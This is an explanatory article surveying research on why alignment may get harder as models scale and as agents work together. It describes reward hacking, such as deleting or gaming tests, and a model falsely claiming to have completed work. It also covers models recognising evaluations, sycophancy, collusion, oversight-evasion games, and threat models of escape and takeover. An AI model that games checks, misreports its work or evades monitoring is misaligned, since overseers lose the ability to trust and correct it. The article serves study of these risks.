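# Why alignment gets harder as models grow and as AI agents work together

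## What does it mean for alignment to get harder?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including respecting limits they did not spell out. Someone who asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass wants the program fixed. An assistant that deletes the test instead is to that extent misaligned, even if it has followed the request literally. Researchers have claimed that alignment gets harder as models grow, and harder still when many models exchange messages to produce a result. Both claims are ambiguous because "harder" has several meanings, and evidence that alignment gets harder in one sense can count against the claim that it gets harder in another.

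### Models, agents and groups of agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Model scale means the number of parameters, which is often in the billions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set a model's parameters by training it in stages. In pretraining, they expose the model to a very large amount of text and other data, and software adjusts the parameters whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to act as an assistant. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in post-training. In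 reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise those that don't. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on a correctness check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Both methods reward something measurable in place of what people actually want, so a model can be rewarded for behaviour like deleting the test.

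An agent is a language model with a role, tools and the ability to take actions in sequence. The model reads its instructions and the record of everything so far, then requests an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. The software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before requesting the next action. So an agent can delete a file by mistake, while a chatbot would only have written a wrong sentence. The agent's next step then starts from the situation the mistake created.

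A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose messages or actions affect one another. In a pipeline, work passes from agent to agent in a fixed sequence. For example, one agent translates a customer's complaint, the next looks up the order, and another drafts the reply. In a team, agents have different roles and a shared goal. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work among subagents. A team building a web shop might have one subagent work on the database, one on the page design and one on testing. In a population, many agents of equal standing interact repeatedly without a manager, as when thousands of personal assistants compete every evening to book restaurant tables for their users.

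### Four meanings of "harder"

People who say that alignment gets harder may mean that systems misbehave more often. They may mean that developers have to do more work (collect more feedback, run more tests, repair more training tasks) just to keep the rate of misbehaviour from rising. Or they may mean that misbehaviour becomes harder to detect, or that each failure does more damage because the system has wider access or is better at carrying out whatever it wrongly sets out to do.

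A model can misbehave less often while its misbehaviour becomes more harmful and harder to detect. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a small set of customers access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document that describes a developer's tests of a new model, that behaviours related to deception had fallen by more than half relative to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that reckless or destructive actions were uniquely rare. When such actions did occur, however, they tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. An early version also sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs, and its competence made this harder, though not impossible, to spot in transcripts.

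There are also signs of the extra work. For the first time, Anthropic held a model back from agent work inside the company for 24 hours while staff ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel. It also adjusted the training at several points in response to bad behaviour. Those assessments still missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when employees used the model under monitoring. These steps illustrate the second meaning, though they don't measure effort in a way that could be plotted against model size.

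Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview said that it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, but put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both judgements can be true because harm requires a model to attempt something harmful and to succeed, and Anthropic estimated these separately. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* relays the company's comparison with mountaineering, where clients hire an experienced guide to take them to more dangerous places.

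Suppose, for example, that a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but users give it five times as many tasks and each failure does twice as much damage. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 5 × 2 = 5 times what it was, even though the model would do better on a test of how often it misbehaves per task.

The recorded rate of misbehaviour also depends on detection, because a developer can only count the misbehaviour it finds. If the true rate stays the same while the share that monitors catch drops from 90% to 45%, the recorded rate halves and the developer sees an improvement. Tests can also make a model look better than it is if it behaves better when it recognises them. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found evidence in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests that the model was considering whether it was being tested,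 without mentioning it. Anthropic judged this figure low enough, together with its other evidence, to leave it a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so the 29% can't show whether this has become more common.

Even the frequency of misbehavior depends on how it is measured. The model did better than its predecessors on most of the measures that Anthropic reported, but worse on one. When outside testers gave it a partly written conversation in which it was already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. All of these are a company's findings about its own product, so the unflattering ones are the most believable.

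### Why size is awkward to study

Outsiders cannot test the first claim directly on the most capable models. The test requires comparing behaviour across model sizes, and the leading laboratories do not publish parameter counts.

Researchers have tried to estimate the parameter counts of closed models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 obscure factual questions, on the reasoning that a model can derive the answer to a logic puzzle but must store a fact like the founding year of a minor museum in its parameters. Li fitted the relation between score and size on 93 models whose size is public, then used it to estimate the size of closed ones. The estimates are uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion parameters could mean anything from roughly 330 billion to 3 trillion. That is precise enough to distinguish a small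 model from an enormous one, but not to tell whether this year's flagship is larger than last year's. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) applies a related idea to 21 closed models but gives only lower bounds.

There is also some doubt about which parameters to count when measuring a model's size. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given piece of text. Li found that the total parameter count is a better predictor of how much such a model knows than the active count, but the same may not hold for how well it behaves.

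So writers use capability or model generation as a stand-in for size, though neither tracks it closely. Li cites an estimate that the capability packed into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months, which would let a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 match one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests. Successive frontier models also differ in much more than size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models. If a new model cheats more than the last one, the cause could be its size, or it could just as well be a new batch of badly checked training tasks. Newer models also don't always do better than earlier ones. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

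Clean comparisons of size therefore come from open model families, in which a developer publishes several models of different sizes built in much the same way. Anyone can download these models, run the same test on each and attribute most of the difference in results to scale. But by Li's estimates, several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open one, so the best-controlled evidence does not cover the systems that people worry about most.

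### When good members make a bad group

The second claim, about groups, depends on whether alignment composes. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Being within a lift's weight limit does not compose, because ten people who can each ride the lift safely can overload it together.

Proofs show that safety does not compose in general either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives about the smallest case possible. One agent has one capability, a second agent has another, and a forbidden goal requires both, so the two can reach it only together. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion in a different formal setting, where an agent counts as unsafe if it ever asks its computer to run a program from some dangerous class. These proofs show that checking every member separately cannot guarantee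 the safety of the group. Finding out how often real groups go wrong takes experiments. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, conclude from their experiments that alignment does not compose by default, though *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that no study it reviews on this question shows that the members were perfectly aligned beforehand. In practice, the useful question is whether a group does worse than its members would alone.

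Ordinary reliability shows how whether a problem has become harder can depend on whether we look at one agent or a whole chain of them. An error rate that hardly matters in one agent can make a long chain fail often. Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each right 99% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result because nobody checks. If errors are independent, all ten steps are right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With fifty steps, the probability falls to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Getting back to 90% would require each step to be right about 99.8% of the time, which means cutting its error rate to roughly a fifth.

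Now let three agents answer the same question and take a majority vote. Each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 2.7%, and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, a large improvement on 10%. But if the three always err on the same cases, the vote adds nothing and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. (Voting also needs members who are right more often than not. Three independent voters who each err 60% of the time produce a wrong majority about 65% of the time.)

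Both results depend on whether the mistakes are independent. If all ten steps of the pipeline failed on the same cases, the whole pipeline would be right 99% of the time, so shared mistakes do less harm to a pipeline than scattered ones. In a vote, though, shared mistakes take away the benefit of having several voters. Such mistakes are likely because developers often build a group from copies of one model. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one copy goes wrong in some situation, others are likely to follow.

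Real agents also read one another's work, and neither calculation includes this. A later agent can catch an earlier one's error or build on it. Anthropic's staff reported a few cases of errors being caught, in which Mythos Preview, acting as orchestrator, kept questioning its subagents about wrong conclusions that would have misled earlier models.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can fail for reasons other than accumulated error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the division of these failures that many researchers now use, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

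Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian convention. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without this training. The researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, so the result doesn't predict how often such failures would happen in real traffic. It does show that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a reasonable rule.

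Conflict arises between agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in which some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Their mildest example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. That assistant may be perfectly aligned with its user, but if every assistant does the same, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody means to keep. Aligning each agent more closely with its own user won't fix this. The phrase "what its users intend" has a fairly clear meaning for a team of agents with one owner, but it may have none for a population of agents that serves thousands of people with competing interests.

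Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. It is typically secret and harms others, as when sellers who should compete keep their prices high together. It also threatens safety measures that depend on one AI system checking another.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can cause these failures, including private information, the spread of errors through networks, and capabilities that appear only in the group. They expect that miscoordination will tend to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where there is no time to communicate. They think conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents would be better at pursuing goals that are at odds with the outcome people want.

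## Why might a larger model be harder to align?

Researchers have proposed several ways that size could make a model harder to align. A larger model might be better at exploiting flaws in its reward. It might also go beyond what its supervisors can understand, revert more easily to what it learned in pretraining, or get better at recognising when it is being tested. Experiments give some support to all of these ideas, but the evidence is usually weakest for the link to size.

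### Exploiting the reward

People can't score every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is the proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Training can raise that score by improving the answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it will keep rewarding length after answers become too long. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where performance on the true goal stops improving.

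Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against those models, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

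They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's parameters. To measure how far either method had moved the output from that of the starting model, they used the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

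R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α governs the early gains, and β governs how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Take an invented case of best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.1. At d = 1 the gain is 0.9. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and reaches zero at d = 10, after which the answers are worse than the ones the developer started with. The proxy score keeps rising the whole way, so a developer who watches only that score sees nothing wrong. (The coefficients don't carry over between methods. In the reinforcement learning formula, the same α and β would put the peak at a d of about 8,100.)

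A larger reward model helped. As it grew, β fell smoothly, and the gold reward peaked later and higher. In the invented example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles the gain at the peak.

Gao and colleagues expected a larger model learning from the reward to over-optimise sooner, but their result was reassuring. They compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from better answers and so had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, though, and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model actively. They thought a model that could do so might not follow this pattern.

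*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a different result from the same year. The researchers wrote nine faulty reward formulas for four simulations (road traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and trained agents on them. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and their number of parameters varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In one traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is short commutes, but the reward is average speed. Smaller networks merged and briefly slowed the traffic behind them. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

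Five of the nine faulty rewards led to lower true reward, and for four of those five, the drop came suddenly once agents reached a certain size. A developer extrapolating from the smaller agents would have had no warning. The other four faulty rewards did not lower true reward, and with one of the Atari rewards, larger agents did better on both the proxy and the true reward.

A plausible reason for the difference is that the faulty traffic reward had a loophole that took some skill to find, and small networks never found it. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, compared two language models that had moved equally far from their starting points, and their reward model had many small errors that either model could find by chance. If this explanation is right, size should matter most where cheating is hard, so programming is a good place to look for the effect.

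*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a test might require a function for recognising prime numbers to reject 7. The agent was told to follow the written task, so it could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated in 76% of realistic software repairs when a single test was wrong, and in 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short self-contained puzzles with a single wrong test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

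The cheating also depended heavily on the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, telling the agent to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Similar instructions did much less for the software repairs, but giving the agent a way to hand the task to a person cut the rate there from 54% to 9%. Since one extra option can remove most of the cheating, it's hard to see it as an inevitable result of scale.

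In contrast to *ImpossibleBench*, *SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking in more capable models. It compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests of the same long task, and treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the strong ones did much better on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller, though no model's gap was zero. The two results are compatible because the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be passed honestly, so extra ability can only help an agent cheat, while in *SpecBench* it can also help the agent write the software properly.

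Ability may also affect how soon a model finds a flaw in its reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment that planted such a flaw by giving responses a bonus whenever they contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that didn't, but both ended up using the word almost every time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts simple grid-world games for language models, traces reward hacking to the model's competence at the start of training. The model is good enough to find a rewarding strategy right away, and settles on it before trying the safe one.

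Then there is the cost of a better proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a given amount of feedback can buy. In their mathematical model, the gain over the starting model can never exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the feedback data, p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much the true quality of responses varies. The smaller of the two terms inside the minimum sets the limit. Allowing more divergence than the data can support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Collecting more data helps, but the gain it can support grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Ignoring p and the constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about 1,000⁴,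 or a trillion, comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this curve with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. All the responses came from a single 4-billion-parameter model, so the experiment can't show that larger models are worse. It does suggest that developers will have to do much more work to get more from human feedback.

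Larger models do have one advantage here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on crude features such as length in its experiments. It also found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

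### Supervisors who understand less than the model

All of these experiments treat some set of labels or tests as the truth. But people who label answers make mistakes, sometimes because the model fools them. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Such errors should become more common as models begin to outperform their supervisors, and collecting more labels from the same people won't remove them.

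Researchers call the problem of supervising a system that is better than its supervisors scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight fails as the difference in ability grows. They treated it as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard, and they rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

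1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

A model's rating in such a game is different from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In their account, a model needs some minimum general ability to play the game at all. Above that minimum, its skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, until more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. If the Guard's line is steeper than the Houdini's, supervision gets easier as both become more capable.

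In debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question, and a third judged which was right. As general ability rose, judges got better at judging, but debaters got no better at misleading them. This pattern held on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither skill changed much. In another game, one model hid a flaw in a program and another inspected it. There, the attackers' skill rose steeply with general ability, while the inspectors' skill barely changed. But the abler attackers gained mostly because more of their flaws worked. Their working flaws were no better hidden than those from weaker models.

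Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens if a weak trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each step is smaller, but all of them must succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. They estimated that, with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, supervision would succeed 9.4% of the time in a role-played escape from an AI company, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game, 13.5% in Mafia, a party game of finding the traitor, and 51.7% in debate. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so a judge that far behind gains almost nothing from debate, even though debate favours the judge as abilities rise together.

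These results come from games in which the Houdinis were instructed to deceive, so they are weak evidence about any real training programme. They do make it easier to see that the argument depends on the difference between the model and its overseer. A larger model increases that difference only if the overseer doesn't improve too.

An overseer can become more capable as models grow by using the model itself for help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People with the assistant substantially outperformed both the assistant alone and people alone, so they must have used much of what the assistant got right and rejected some of what it got wrong. However, the experiment didn't test an assistant that hides its mistakes, which is harder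 to handle than one that only makes them.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and its effects can be shallow. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them.

Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, which is mathematically close to predicting it. A model with limited capacity does best overall by compressing its largest dataset well, even if it compresses smaller ones poorly. According to the theorem, when a developer then trains the model on a little new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data,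 the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one does most of the stretching. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they name as the main theoretical limitation of their work.

They measured the tendency in two ways. To measure what they call resistance, they saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers. Training the later copy to answer like the earlier one was easier in every comparison, as measured by lower training error. The difference was sometimes substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

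To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe behaviour and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe behaviour. A separate model scored the responses. The models given more examples of safe behaviour started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and could end up less safe than models given fewer. The researchers repeated this with Qwen models, an open family from Alibaba, of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In the larger models, the score fell faster at first and then more slowly. They take this to mean that rebound grows with size. Rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining data, which matters because developers usually give larger models more of it.

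Three models, none of them large by current standards, are weak evidence for a trend. The resistance results don't strengthen that evidence. They include two Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the advantage of going backwards is smaller in the 13-billion model in five of the nine comparisons and larger in the other four. Ji and colleagues list whether elasticity intensifies with parameter count as a question for later work.

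The rebound result could also arise simply because larger models learn more from each example. A fast learner would pick up unsafe behaviour quickly, then level off because there was little left to learn, with or without a pull from pretraining. To test this, researchers could train models of several sizes on a habit that neither pretraining nor post-training favours. If the larger models learned it as fast as they learned unsafe behaviour, elasticity would not be needed to explain the rebound.

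The practical worry is only partly about the trend, because a few hundred examples were enough to undo safety training at every model size in the experiment. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, whereas the operator of a closed model controls its further training and can repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### Recognising a test

Those tests are only useful if the model behaves the same way in them as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability increases with model size according to a power law, meaning that multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the ability by another fixed factor.

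The evidence comes from linear probes, which look for a signal in a model's internal activity. The researchers gave each model 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and recorded the activity at each layer as a list of numbers. The average difference between the two kinds of prompt gives a direction in the space of those numbers. They then checked whether that direction could separate 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the scores moved further from 0.5 as size increased.

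The researchers left Qwen models out of the main analysis because of unusual results and suspected contamination of their training data, and one of the larger models, Gemma-3-27B, was an outlier. The study also included only one or two sizes from most families. Manek (2026) studied the same question in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, using more sizes per family and including Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

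| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
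| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The power law doesn't hold here. As model size increases, the probe score goes up, down and up again in Qwen, and falls in Gemma. The highest probe score, 0.873, came from the smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion parameters, which did no better than chance when asked. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts, which could have explained the odd results, and found no sign that they had.

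The location of the clearest signal in the network changed more regularly. In Qwen it moved from the last layers of the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models to the first few layers of the two largest, and Gemma showed a similar but weaker shift. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the test setting more abstractly, which makes it available in earlier layers. But the first layers have done very little processing, so a probe that works best there may be detecting little more than the wording of the prompts, in which case it isn't measuring awareness in any interesting sense.

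Neither study shows models behaving differently because they recognised a test. A probe can find information that the model never uses. The largest models in these experiments are also well below the frontier, and Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview cover only one model. So it is still unclear whether awareness of being tested grows steadily with model size.

If larger models are better at recognising tests, this could distort the comparisons needed to establish whether they are harder to align. Suppose that a small and a large model both misbehave in 10% of ordinary tasks, and that both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the small model recognises 20% of tests and the large one 80%, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 8% and 2%. The large model will appear to misbehave a quarter as often, even though the two are equally likely to misbehave in ordinary use. Good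 results from a large model are therefore weaker evidence than the same results from a small one, unless the tester has independent reason to think that the model couldn't tell it was being tested.

### More access and less checking

A model can also become more dangerous with no change in its behaviour, because people change how they use it. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, separates this from two other reasons for concern. First, more capable models may be more likely to deceive and work against their developers, particularly if they do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Second, they are better at causing harm if they try, whether by quietly sabotaging safety research or by escaping the company's control.

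Companies also have reason to use more capable models with fewer precautions. A weak model can't do much valuable work, so companies keep it away from high-stakes tasks, limit what it can access, and have people check its output wherever a mistake would be serious. These precautions also limit the harm it can do. Once a model is good enough to work alone, the same precautions limit how much useful work it can do. Redwood Research expects companies to run powerful models autonomously, at massive scale and with wide access, because doing so will be very productive if nothing goes wrong.

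Misbehaviour can do more damage even as it gets rarer. An agent that occasionally picks the wrong file to delete is only a nuisance when a person approves every deletion. If it works unsupervised on a company's live databases, the same error rate can be ruinous.

Redwood Research roughly estimates the combined effect of its three reasons, assuming that the developer makes no particular effort against hidden misalignment. For AI systems that triple the speed of AI research, it guesses a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for systems that speed research up tenfold and 25% for systems just able to automate it fully. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and they reflect one analyst's judgement rather than measurement. The risk rises steeply partly because the systems could do more and partly because people would let them do more. A developer can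 limit the second cause by keeping checks in place even once they slow the work down.

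## Do larger models misbehave more, and in what way?

Researchers can check directly whether size makes models misbehave by running the same test on models of several sizes and counting the failures. They have done this many times since 2022 and found trends in both directions. Larger models were more likely to agree with users in early tests and mostly less likely to in later ones. Larger models often behave better than small ones when released, but further training seems to change them more.

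### Early results

Some of the first evidence concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues (2022) showed Anthropic's internal models a user's views on subjects such as politics and philosophy, then asked the models for their own opinions. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more likely to repeat the user's opinion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback didn't reduce this tendency, and sometimes increased it.

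Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same trend in PaLM, a family of Google models. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. They saw no clear reason for this, but suggested that larger models may be better at identifying which answer fits the user's views. If so, part of the trend reflects ability, because a model has to recognize which answer a conservative user would prefer before it can tailor its answer to that user.

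The researchers also tested the models on false sums. When asked plainly whether 1 + 1 = 956446, nearly all the models disagreed. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and endorsed the sum, they tended to agree. A short round of extra training, on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion, almost eliminated this in the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began agreeing with every false sum, perhaps because it was too weak to recognise which claims were false. So larger models were more sycophantic about opinions, but easier to train out of agreeing with false sums.

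Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also found that alignment training suited larger models better. They measured the "alignment tax", the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave well. Small models scored much worse after this training on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did no worse on questions with worked examples, and improved on questions without them. Training also made large models more truthful, and the gain grew with size. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

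The organisers of a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize then asked for tasks on which larger models do worse. They chose eleven from more than eighty entries, using results from models with up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022; a different Wei) ran all eleven on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

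Their tentative explanation is that each task contains a distraction. One task tells the model to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit, which is 9. A model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1. Small models can neither do the sum nor follow the instruction, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the sum, so they do that instead of following the instruction. Large models can learn to ignore the distraction, though on this task even a model with 540 billion parameters didn't.

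The recoveries were often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. The four tasks that kept getting worse included resisting prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model is only supposed to process. A single worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on all four. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the prize, describes reversals in both directions, including tasks on which performance improved with size and then got worse. Trends measured on small models, whether they show improvement or decline, are therefore a poor guide to what much larger ones will do.

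In later tests, larger models have mostly been less sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites SYCON Bench, a test of 17 models that measures how soon a model gives in when a user keeps pressing it. Larger models held out longer, though alignment training made models more sycophantic. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 56 open models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 13 kinds of manipulation. Size was the main predictor of how vulnerable a model was. Training models to follow instructions usually made large ones more robust, but could make small ones less so.

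These results don't necessarily contradict the early ones, because the questions were different. Perez's test asked for opinions on questions with no correct answer, so agreeing with the user couldn't make a model's answer wrong. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy* asked about facts, and separated how strongly a model initially favours the truth from how far manipulation moves it. Suppose a user's pressure shifts a model 2 points towards a false answer. A model that initially favoured the true answer by 3 points will still give it, but one that favoured it by only 1 point will switch to the false answer. Knowing more can therefore protect a model on factual questions without reducing its tendency to please people.

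### Newer models, before and after further training

Agents can misbehave in more serious ways than being too agreeable. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents for harmful behaviour, found that smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family misbehaved more. The rates were 18.5% for nano (the smallest version), 14.3% for mini and 12.5% for the full model. When the scenarios offered only an opportunity to misbehave, without the full test's other conditions, the rates were 20.2%, 18.1% and 8.9%.

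OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but their names make the order clear. Only the largest misbehaved more under the full conditions than when it just had the opportunity. The smaller two may have failed for reasons mostly unrelated to what the full scenarios added, which would fit with carelessness.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents a performance target that they can reach more easily by breaking a rule. It found opposite trends in two model families. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss family, safety declined substantially with size. In 12.5% of cases, the 20-billion-parameter model behaved safely and the 120-billion one did not. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, safety improved with size. Only the larger model behaved safely in 16.2% of cases, and only the smaller one did in 1.2%.

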